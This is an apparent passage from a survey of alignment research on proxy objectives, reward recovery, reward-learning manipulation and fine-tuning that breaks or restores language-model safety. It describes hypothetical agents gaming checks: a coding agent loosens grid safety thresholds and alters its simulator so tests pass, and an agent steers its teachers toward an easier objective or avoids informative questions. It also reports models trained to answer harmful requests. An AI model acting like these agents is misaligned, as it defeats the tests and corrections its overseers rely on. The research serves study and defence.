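Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the part in brackets depends on how rare good outcomes are, and a long description doesn't make an outcome rare. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, this part reaches a terabyte only if $\epsilon$ is about 1 in $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$. The theorem doesn't establish how small $\epsilon$ or $p$ is in practice.

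It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same value. The bound then depends on the probability of reaching any outcome in a group, which can be much higher than the probability of reaching a particular one. If that probability is one in a thousand, the bound in the example falls to about 4,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping doesn't help if actions have deterministic results and the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. Whether real environments meet these conditions is an open question.

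Under these conditions, an agent is dangerous because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The looser thresholds would reduce outages until a catastrophic blackout occurred.

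A third theorem shows that limited capability can be better than none. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimisation let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy. A penalty for moving too far from uninformed behaviour limits the optimisation, much like the penalty in RLHF. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level.

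The model gives the designer no chance to correct the proxy, because the proxy never changes and one outcome can cover the whole future. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want, which would reduce the information needed at the start, but they do not establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. They also leave open whether their results apply to models that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further changes.

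### Nearly correct objectives

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study three kinds of guarantee that an agent's values are close, but not necessarily identical, to human values. They call a set of values catastrophic if an agent that pursues it with unlimited optimising power always drives human value to its minimum.

In a world with finitely many states, the designers guarantee that the agent and humans disagree about at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. If humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic set of values can meet this guarantee exactly when $\beta$ is at least one divided by the number of states, because a single wrong value is enough. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent can agree with humans about the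 other three and still rate the collision highest. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so even an error rate of one in a million doesn't rule out catastrophic values.

The test allows more errors when some states are perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about all the perfect states and one bad state. If 20 of 100 states are perfect and humans assign at least three different values overall, an agent must disagree with humans about at least 21 states to be catastrophic.

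In a continuous world, the designers guarantee that large disagreements between an agent's values and human values are rare. Cross and colleagues prove that no such guarantee, however strict, excludes every catastrophic set of values. The agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still have one spike at the worst possible state. The spike can be so narrow that random checks almost never find it, but an agent with enough optimising power will.

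The last guarantee is that the agent cares about everything humans care about, though it may weigh these things differently. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Under this guarantee, catastrophe in the strict sense is possible only for unusual sets of options. An option is efficient if improving any aspect of it would make another worse. More generally, such an agent can reduce human value to a given level or below exactly when some efficient option is that bad for humans. Designers who can describe the options could therefore look for the efficient option that is worst for humans and try to make it unavailable.

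These theorems prove that dangerous values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that their spike example isn't very natural and that estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce. The results also describe what happens as optimising power grows without limit.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions. Suppose one action in a million is disastrous but looks excellent to the agent. An agent that always takes the best-looking action may choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it per decision. If the disaster is permanent, even this risk limits how long the agent can run, because over 10,000 independent decisions at that risk, the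 chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

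## Recovering a reward function from behaviour or preferences

Designers who can't write down an objective can try to learn it from people's preferences or behaviour. Learning it from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. An auditor may use the same methods to find out which reward an existing agent acts on.

### Different rewards, same data

A courier takes the river road every morning, perhaps for the view or because it has less traffic. If both motives would lead to the same choice every day, no record of the courier's routes can distinguish them. In general, if two reward functions produce the same data, any method gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

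The data-processing inequality expresses this limit in one line:

$$I(R;\hat{R}) \leq I(R;D).$$

Here $R$ is the true reward function, $D$ is the data, and $\hat{R}$ is anything computed from the data alone. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose 16 reward functions are equally likely, so picking the right one takes 4 bits. If the data reveal only which of eight pairs contains the right one, they provide 3 bits, and the best possible method is right half the time. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a safe proxy must contain a certain number of bits of information, and the same limit applies to those bits.

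Some ambiguity in a recovered reward function is harmless. For example, adding 5 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A reward function therefore counts as identifiable if the data determine it up to a stated set of harmless changes.

### Potential shaping

The most important of these changes is potential shaping. It gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

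Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 0 in a state called Start and 10 in a state called Goal, where the robot can stay forever. Entering Goal adds $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ to the reward, and each later step there adds $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. Discounted back to the step on which the robot enters, the total change is

$$9 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 - \cdots = 9 - 9 = 0.$$

The robot can't gain by entering and leaving Goal either, because leaving subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 one step later and cancels the 9 added on entering. Every policy's total return changes by the same amount, minus the potential of the starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every MDP.

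If the task ended when the robot reached Goal, the robot would gain 9 and never lose it. States that end the task must therefore have a potential of 0.

### When the environment changes

Suppose Start has two doors. The left one leads to Goal, and the right one is locked, so trying it leaves the robot in Start. The true reward is 1 for each step spent in Goal. An observer recovers a reward that differs from it by the shaping above, and writes it down for each state and action:

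| | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, left door | 0 | 9 |
| Start, right door | 0 | 0 |
| Goal, any action | 1 | 0 |

In this building, the two rewards give every policy the same value. Going straight through the left door, for example, is worth 9 under both. Suppose someone then locks the left door and opens the right one. Under the true reward, the robot should go right, which is again worth 9. Under the recovered reward, it earns 9 for each push on the locked left door, or 90 in total, so it keeps pushing forever. The 9 was a reward for arriving in Goal, but the observer had attached it to an action that no longer leads there.

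The observer could attach the reward to the move from Start to Goal instead. But nobody went through the right door in the original building, so the data place no limit on the reward for doing so. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value in the new one.

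### What a second agent reveals

The behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action reveals little about its reward function, since a reward of zero everywhere would explain it too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies entropy-regularized agents, which earn a bonus for randomness in their choices. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so an observer can infer how much better they are from how often it takes them.

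Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with such a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ can assign any number to each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 values. The policy fixes 300 of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the other 100 remain free, one per state. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next states. The formula also contains the transition probabilities $p$ of the old environment, which is why the recovered reward failed when the doors changed.

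Observing a second agent with the same reward can resolve the ambiguity if that agent has a different discount factor or acts in a sufficiently different environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means a change to $v$ in one problem can't be offset by a change in the other, unless one of the changes is the same for every state.

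The two-door building meets this condition. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the left door 79% of the time under either reward in the table. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would choose it 65% of the time under the true reward and 99% under the recovered one. But if the second agent's discount factor is 0.89, the two predictions are 78% and 80%, and it takes more than a thousand observed choices to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn that two problems can satisfy the theorem and still be too similar for practical use.

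A deadline can replace the second agent, because an agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. In the original warehouse, three-step jobs that start in Dock are enough if the observer sees many of them and knows the reward for the final position. Irreversible moves also limit what can be learned about the agent's reward. In one endless job, an entropy-regularized robot would eventually enter Annex or Pit, and the observer would never see it act in Dock again.

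### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined with unlimited data from one known environment:

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of an agent that takes better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is split among its possible results |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
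| The total reward of every complete run | Shaping with potential 0 in the starting states, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | The scale and the rewards of impossible transitions, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

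Noisy comparisons contain more information than error-free ones. In the usual model, a person picks the better of two runs 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The error rate reveals the size of the difference, whereas someone who never errs reveals only the order. If designers know only that A is better than B and B is better than C, they can't work out whether getting B for certain is better than a coin flip between A and C. But the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing the exact pattern of errors and repeating each comparison many times.

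The reward function needs to be recovered only as far as its intended use requires. The data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result when used. An agent that will work in the environment where the data came from only needs the optimal actions to be right. Most of the sources in the table allow this, except error-free comparisons when outcomes are random.

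Testing for traps requires more than a reward that gives the correct optimal policy. Suppose an observer recovers the original warehouse's reward with a discount factor of 0.9, and the result includes a potential of $-5$ in Pit. Each step in Pit appears to earn $0.9 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.5$, while driving over the ledge appears to lose 4.5, once. The optimal policy is still correct, but every location now has an optimal gain of 0.5. By Dai's definition the warehouse would therefore count as recoverable, although a robot in Pit really earns nothing forever.

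Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward function if each source rules out some reward functions that the other allows. They expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity more, because most sources within a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

### People of unknown rationality

These results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour.

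If someone takes the stairs every day, they might like stairs and act rationally, want nothing and take the stairs regardless, or hate stairs and reliably do the opposite of what would be best. All three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and for any reward there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour from it. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to whatever they do there.

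An agent that tries to serve this person can therefore fail badly. Whichever policy it chooses, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a little extra code can generate the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. A little more code can turn the behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that always picks the action with the largest immediate reward. The program for the absurd explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest program for any explanation that fits. Reversing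 the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't even distinguish what people want from the exact opposite.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The part they do prove depends on a programming language in which the short steps really are short.

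To recover a reward, designers have to add assumptions that can't be learned from observation alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The most common is that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities given by a known formula. The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Skalse and colleagues apply under this assumption. A weaker assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out the explanation that the person hates stairs, but not the explanation that the person's reward is for doing whatever they do.

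Designers can also model particular biases. Many people prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. If the discount factor per day is constant, the first choice requires a factor below about 0.91 and the second requires one above it. A method that assumes constant discounting therefore has to treat one choice as a mistake or infer an extra reward to explain it. A model in which people discount the near future more steeply fits both choices.

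Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models of behaviour and expect that none will ever be exact. They point to experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the recovered reward, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, but have had considerable practical difficulties.

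Information about how someone reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call is consistent with both. An observer who could see whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's manner could tell which reward she had, but only if they knew what each part of the calculation represented.

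### Means learned as ends

A wrong assumption about how people judge behaviour can distort the learned reward function even if those people are perfectly rational. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who compare short pieces of behaviour. They judge each piece by where it leads as well as by the reward within it, but the standard method of learning from preferences attributes the whole judgement to that reward.

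Their example has three states, here called Common, Means and End. From Common, the agent reaches Means with a small probability per step, say 1%. In Means it can stay or move on to End, and from End it returns to Common. The true reward is 0 in Common, $-1$ in Means and, say, 100 in End. The best policy always moves on from Means to End and averages 0.97 per step. Staying in Means forever earns $-1$ per step, the worst possible result.

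Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state, with unlimited data that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. This part holds in any MDP with finitely many states. In the example, with the constant chosen to make Common 0, it gives:

| | Common | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
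| Learned reward | 0 | 97 | 99 |

Means has almost as high a value as End because it is only one step from End. An agent trained on the learned reward stays in Means because, under that reward, staying yields 97 per step and moving on yields only about 2 per step on average. A much smaller error has the same effect. If the learned reward were correct except for a reward of 5 in Means, the agent would still stay, because staying would yield 5 per step and moving on about 1.

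Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching a promising state, but takes that reward back while the agent stays there. The learned reward here adds the value of Means again at every step.

The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely return to its real goal but can easily stay in a state that leads to it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key, which ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns to reward short periods in which patients resist a compulsion. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist would get more reward by never moving on to longer periods.

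Their theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. Comparing longer pieces of behaviour gives a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. They suggest separating reward from value when interpreting people's choices, but doubt that anyone can do this perfectly.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Auditors have begun to apply these methods to language models trained with RLHF. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then recovered a reward by comparing the models' output before and after this training. The recovered reward predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. In a simpler test with one-adjective answers, the recovered reward correctly classified 90% of the acceptable answers, but its ranking of answers correlated at only 0.40 with the true ranking.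 A recovered reward can therefore separate good answers from bad ones but still rank the good ones poorly.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function, and narrowed it over five rounds of data. They then retrained the original model on the average reward from each round. With the reward from round 1, the model learned to exploit the reward's flaws by repeating itself, drifting off topic or stopping mid-sentence to avoid toxic words. With the rewards from later rounds, it became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward and still wrote fluently. Processing the data in rounds narrowed the distribution far more than using a single round, even when accuracy was similar, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much ambiguity remains.

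However, a narrow distribution doesn't prove that the inferred reward is correct. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If the true reward depends on something else, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong reward.

The method of Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, starts from the fact that RLHF with a penalty for drifting has a known best solution. If a model reaches it, its reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

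$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before RLHF, $\pi_E$ the model after it, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If RLHF made one answer four times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by $\beta \log 8$, or about $2.1\beta$. The constant $c(x)$ stays unknown, so the method can't compare answers to different prompts. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ doesn't know the scale either.

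In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the one answer from the RLHF model among several from the earlier model. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward. When they trained the earlier model on the recovered reward, a judge preferred its answers to those of the original RLHF model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two models were nearly equivalent.

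They then split the recovered reward into features and looked for features that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking, where a model scores highly without doing what people want. Penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23% to 8% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. Finding the features took about 100 to 500 examples, so an auditor has to know beforehand what kind of hacking to look for.

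Potential shaping also matters when an auditor wants to recover a reward for each token, the word or word fragment that a model adds at each step. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the logarithm of a token's probability in a fine-tuned model equals the token's reward plus a difference in potential. When these logarithms are added up over a whole answer, the potentials cancel except at the two ends. The model's probabilities therefore determine which of two complete answers to a prompt has the higher reward, but not how the reward is divided among the tokens.

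These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly short answers to single prompts. They don't show how well the methods would work for an agent whose actions change what it finds at the next step. An auditor of such an agent would again face the problem of the two doors. The methods also need output from the model before RLHF, so an auditor can't apply them if the developers kept neither a checkpoint of that model nor a record of its answers.

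## Keeping and restoring an objective during training

An agent that is still learning its reward function can affect the evidence it learns from, because its actions determine what it sees next. An auditor who recovers a reward function from old recordings has no such influence. If one objective is easier to satisfy than another, the agent may gain by steering the people who teach it toward the easier one. Even if the agent learns the right objective, later training can overwrite it.

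### An agent that picks its own objective

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and the first answer is final. The child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can therefore choose an objective by choosing which parent to ask, and asking the mother brings ten times the reward, even though her answer teaches the child nothing new.

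In their model, a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function once the history $h_n$ of actions and observations is complete. Let $e(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every earlier point $h_m$ in the history,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[e(h_n) \mid h_m\right]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent may still learn a great deal, but it can't shift the average of what it will learn. The child can, so the child's process is riggable.

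A stricter property is that the agent only discovers the right objective and has no part in creating it. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function $R$ depends on the environment $\mu$ alone, and the history matters only as evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n).$$

If the parents always agree and both answers are equally likely, the child's process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals which kind of family the child is in.

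If the parents instead decide independently, each with even odds, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which parent the child asks.

### What connects the two properties

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't change the facts by investigating them and can't expect the evidence to favour one side on average. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same $e(h_n)$ after every history. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments, but it leaves the probability of every observation unchanged. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same under both processes.

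The independent parents show how this works. Write $B$ for the banker's reward function and $D$ for the doctor's, and attach a reward function to each kind of family:

| Parents' answers | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $1.5B - 0.5D$ |
| One of each | $0.5B + 0.5D$ |
| Both "doctor" | $1.5D - 0.5B$ |

A child who hears "banker" from one parent knows that the other is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The average of the first two rows is $B$, as it should be. After "doctor", the average of the last two rows is $D$. The reward function now depends only on the family, so the process is uninfluenceable. However, no parent would recognise $1.5B - 0.5D$ as their advice. The theorem proves that the two processes are mathematically equivalent, but it does not guarantee that an unriggable process leads to the objective its designers meant.

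Armstrong and colleagues give an example of an agent that benefits from manipulating an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the objectives without swapping the sides, so that its objective becomes for the other side to win. Each objective still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

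A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that gives less reward under every reward function. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 from asking the father, even though asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward function. An optimal agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions, such as swapping or rescaling them, would make the optimal agent do so.

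### Pointless questions and avoided ones

They tested these effects on a small grid with money to the north of the agent (worth 10 to a banker) and a stethoscope to the south (worth 1 to a doctor). The father is one square to the west and the mother is two squares to the east. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks someone, it considers both careers equally likely to be right. In the table, the mother's answer counts as correct.

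| What the agent knows about the answers | What it learns to do | Reward it expects | True reward | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

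In the second row, the agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor". It avoids asking because the answer would remove its half share in the banker's reward.

The remedy is to define the objective by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, in this case walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in it an hour ago can't influence its objective. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in it an hour from now can write its own objective. An agent told to maximise the reward that would have been in it if nobody had switched the agent on can still write a message, but gains nothing by it.

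This protects the objective from the agent, but it also preserves any mistake in the default. If the mother is wrong, the father can no longer correct her. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to keep correcting the objective therefore has to limit the agent's means of influencing the corrections, because the agent may have a reason to do so.

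### Is overwritten behaviour gone for good?

Konduru uses "structural irreversibility" to mean that no general procedure can restore overwritten behaviour without a checkpoint or retraining. "Behaviour" here means the model's output probabilities, so two models with different parameters have the same behaviour if those probabilities match.

Training can destroy information. Suppose a model has a single parameter, stored to seven decimal places, and each training step removes 10% of its distance from 1. If the parameter starts at 3, it is stored as 1.0000531 after 100 steps, and someone who knows the training rule can run it backwards to recover the 3 to within about 0.002. After 200 steps, a parameter that started at 3 and one that started at 0 are both stored as 1.0000000, so no calculation can tell them apart. Similarly, no method can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same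 data.

In this example, whether the old value is recoverable depends on how long the training lasted, how precisely the computer stores the result and who remembers the training rule. Konduru's lemma makes a much more general claim that, outside a few special cases, the restored model always differs from the original by at least some fixed amount. Konduru's reason is that undoing the training without the old parameters requires solving a non-convex problem, in which a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. The conclusion doesn't follow, because ordinary training is also a non-convex problem and developers solve it well enough every day. The argument, which is only a proof sketch, suggests that exact restoration is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

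To measure restoration, Konduru proposes a recoverability factor:

$$\text{RF} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{original}, \text{restored})}{D(\text{original}, \text{changed})}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. If training moved the model by 2 and the repair leaves a difference of 0.5, the factor is 0.75. A perfect repair scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0. (Konduru gives 0 as the minimum, but a repair that makes matters worse would score below it.)

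Konduru altered two language models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, without keeping a copy of the original parameters. Larger alterations produced greater divergence from the original, ranging from 0.17 to 14.7 in the smaller model and from 0.36 to 15.6 in the larger. Konduru reports a recoverability factor of 0 throughout, but the factor had to be 0 because nothing in the test moved the parameters back. A separate comparison in the same paper gives recoverability of 30%, 40% and 10% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which contradicts the zeros.

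Konduru recommends instead freezing the original parameters and putting the new behaviour into a small removable module. Removing the module gave a factor of 1. This is a sensible way to build a model, but the frozen parameters are a checkpoint. The experiments therefore confirm that developers can go back if they still have the old parameters, but include no serious attempt to do so without them.

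### Unsafe, safe, unsafe again

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer harmful requests, which they call misalignment, and then trained them to be safe again, which they call realignment. For misalignment they used 390 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They then asked each model 1,900 other harmful questions and used a majority vote of three AI judges to count the unsafe answers. The majority verdict matched human labels in 84% of a sample of 200.

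With one training method, just 13 examples were enough to seriously weaken the safety of two of the four models. The most effective method for misaligning the models was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and to favour it over the rejected one. It raised the share of unsafe answers from 35% to 76% in Llama 3.1 and from 2% to 80% in Gemma 2, which had resisted most of the other methods.

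Zhang and colleagues then put Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, through five rounds of misalignment and realignment with ORPO. They realigned it with three different sets of data:

- With 950 comparisons from a public safety dataset called safe-rlhf, realignment worked well at first. But in later rounds the model was less safe after each realignment, and also less unsafe after each misalignment.
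- With 500 comparisons from another dataset, hh-rlhf, the first realignment only reduced unsafe answers from 74% to 63%. In later rounds neither kind of training changed much, and the share settled at about 77%.
- With the same 390 questions as in misalignment, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, realignment was most effective. Even so, the two steps did not cancel, and their effects weakened from round to round.

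As in the last result, opposite lessons rarely cancel exactly. If the one-parameter model starts at 0 and trains for one step towards 1, it moves to 0.1. It is now 1.1 away from −1 instead of 1, so a step towards −1 covers 10% of that longer distance, or 0.11, and the model ends up at −0.01.

Realignment can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues realigned Gemma 2 models that had resisted misalignment, some methods made them less safe. In one Llama 3.1 model, realignment reduced the average score on four tests of general ability from 77.5 to 55.8, largely because the model followed instructions less reliably. ORPO was the best method for breaking safety, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares pairs of answers without training the model to imitate either, usually restored it better. DPO also reduced general ability somewhat.

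### Faster the second time

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how quickly a model relearns behavior that later training has reversed. They trained models on safe answers for up to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value, and then on the safe answers again. The longer the original safety training, the faster the safety rate rose in the last stage, even though all the models started that stage with nearly the same rate.

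The same happened in reverse. Models that had learned harmful behaviour, then unlearned it through training on good advice, relearned the harmful behaviour faster. This also happened when models were trained to write positive or negative film reviews, so the effect isn't specific to safety.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how one training step changes the probability $S$ of an acceptable answer. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single word and training on one word doesn't directly affect the scores of others, it is approximately

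$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i - S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ in the training data. The model gives answer $i$ with probability $a_i$ when its answer is acceptable, and with probability $b_i$ when it isn't. The first sum is the effect of the training data. The other two terms, which Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, depend only on the model's current answer probabilities.

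Suppose two models each answer acceptably half the time, so a test of how often they do so would show no difference between them. There are ten acceptable and ten unacceptable answers, and the training data contain only one of the acceptable ones. One model is new and gives all ten acceptable answers equally often, so its bracket is 0.1. The other saw the answer in the data during earlier training and still gives it in half of its acceptable replies. Its bracket is about 0.41, so it improves four times as fast.

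The difference does show in the probabilities of particular answers. In one run with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average probability per token of the original safe answers was about 25% before any safety training, 32% after 128 steps of safety training and the reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and the reversal. Another model had written all of these safe answers, so part of what the Gemma model retained may have been that model's style. Realigning with safe answers from a different writer would show how much of the speed of realignment comes from what the model learned about safety.

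The formula also predicts that narrow lessons are less stable. If all of a model's acceptable answers are the same sentence, $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 instead of 0.1, and at $S = 0.5$ the rebound changes from 0 to −0.45. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on the narrower sets were less safe to begin with and lost their safety faster during later training, even when the later data were harmless.

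The theory assumes that each example's effect on the others stays roughly stable during training. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments only check whether the overall pattern fits the theory.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

| | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
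|---|---|---|
| Models in the safety tests | Llama 3.1 8B, already trained for safety | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, before safety training |
| Training | ORPO on a small added module, then merged into the model | Supervised fine-tuning of all parameters |
| Data per stage | 390 to 950 examples | 8,192 examples |
| Sequence | Unsafe then safe, five times | Safe, unsafe, safe |
| Measure | Unsafe answers at the end of each stage | Speed of change from equal starting scores |
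| Result | Later realignments end less safe | Longer earlier training makes realignment faster |

Zhang and colleagues measured where training ended, while Huang and colleagues measured how fast it progressed at the start. Both results can be true of the same model, because training can progress faster at first and still end with a worse result.

The two studies' findings on repeated misalignment are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found that a model that has been misaligned once becomes misaligned again faster. Zhang and colleagues found that later rounds of misalignment had less effect, although the model was already less safe when those rounds began. If each stage was long enough for the model to settle, faster misalignment would not have changed the result. The two training methods may also behave differently. Researchers could test these explanations by running five rounds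 with each method, starting each stage from equal scores, and recording the speed of misalignment as well as the end point.

### Can a model become unteachable?

A more speculative concern is that a model could lose its teachability, meaning that further corrections hardly change its behaviour. Konduru suggests a related decline, in which each round of training mixes new behaviour more thoroughly with old, making the old behaviour progressively harder to restore. The same repair would score lower on the recoverability factor after each round, until it achieved nothing.

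Losing the ability to correct a model is different from losing the ability to restore its earlier behaviour. A model may learn new lessons easily even though nobody can bring back its exact earlier behaviour, and a model that no longer responds to correction is fully recoverable if someone kept a checkpoint from before it stopped responding.

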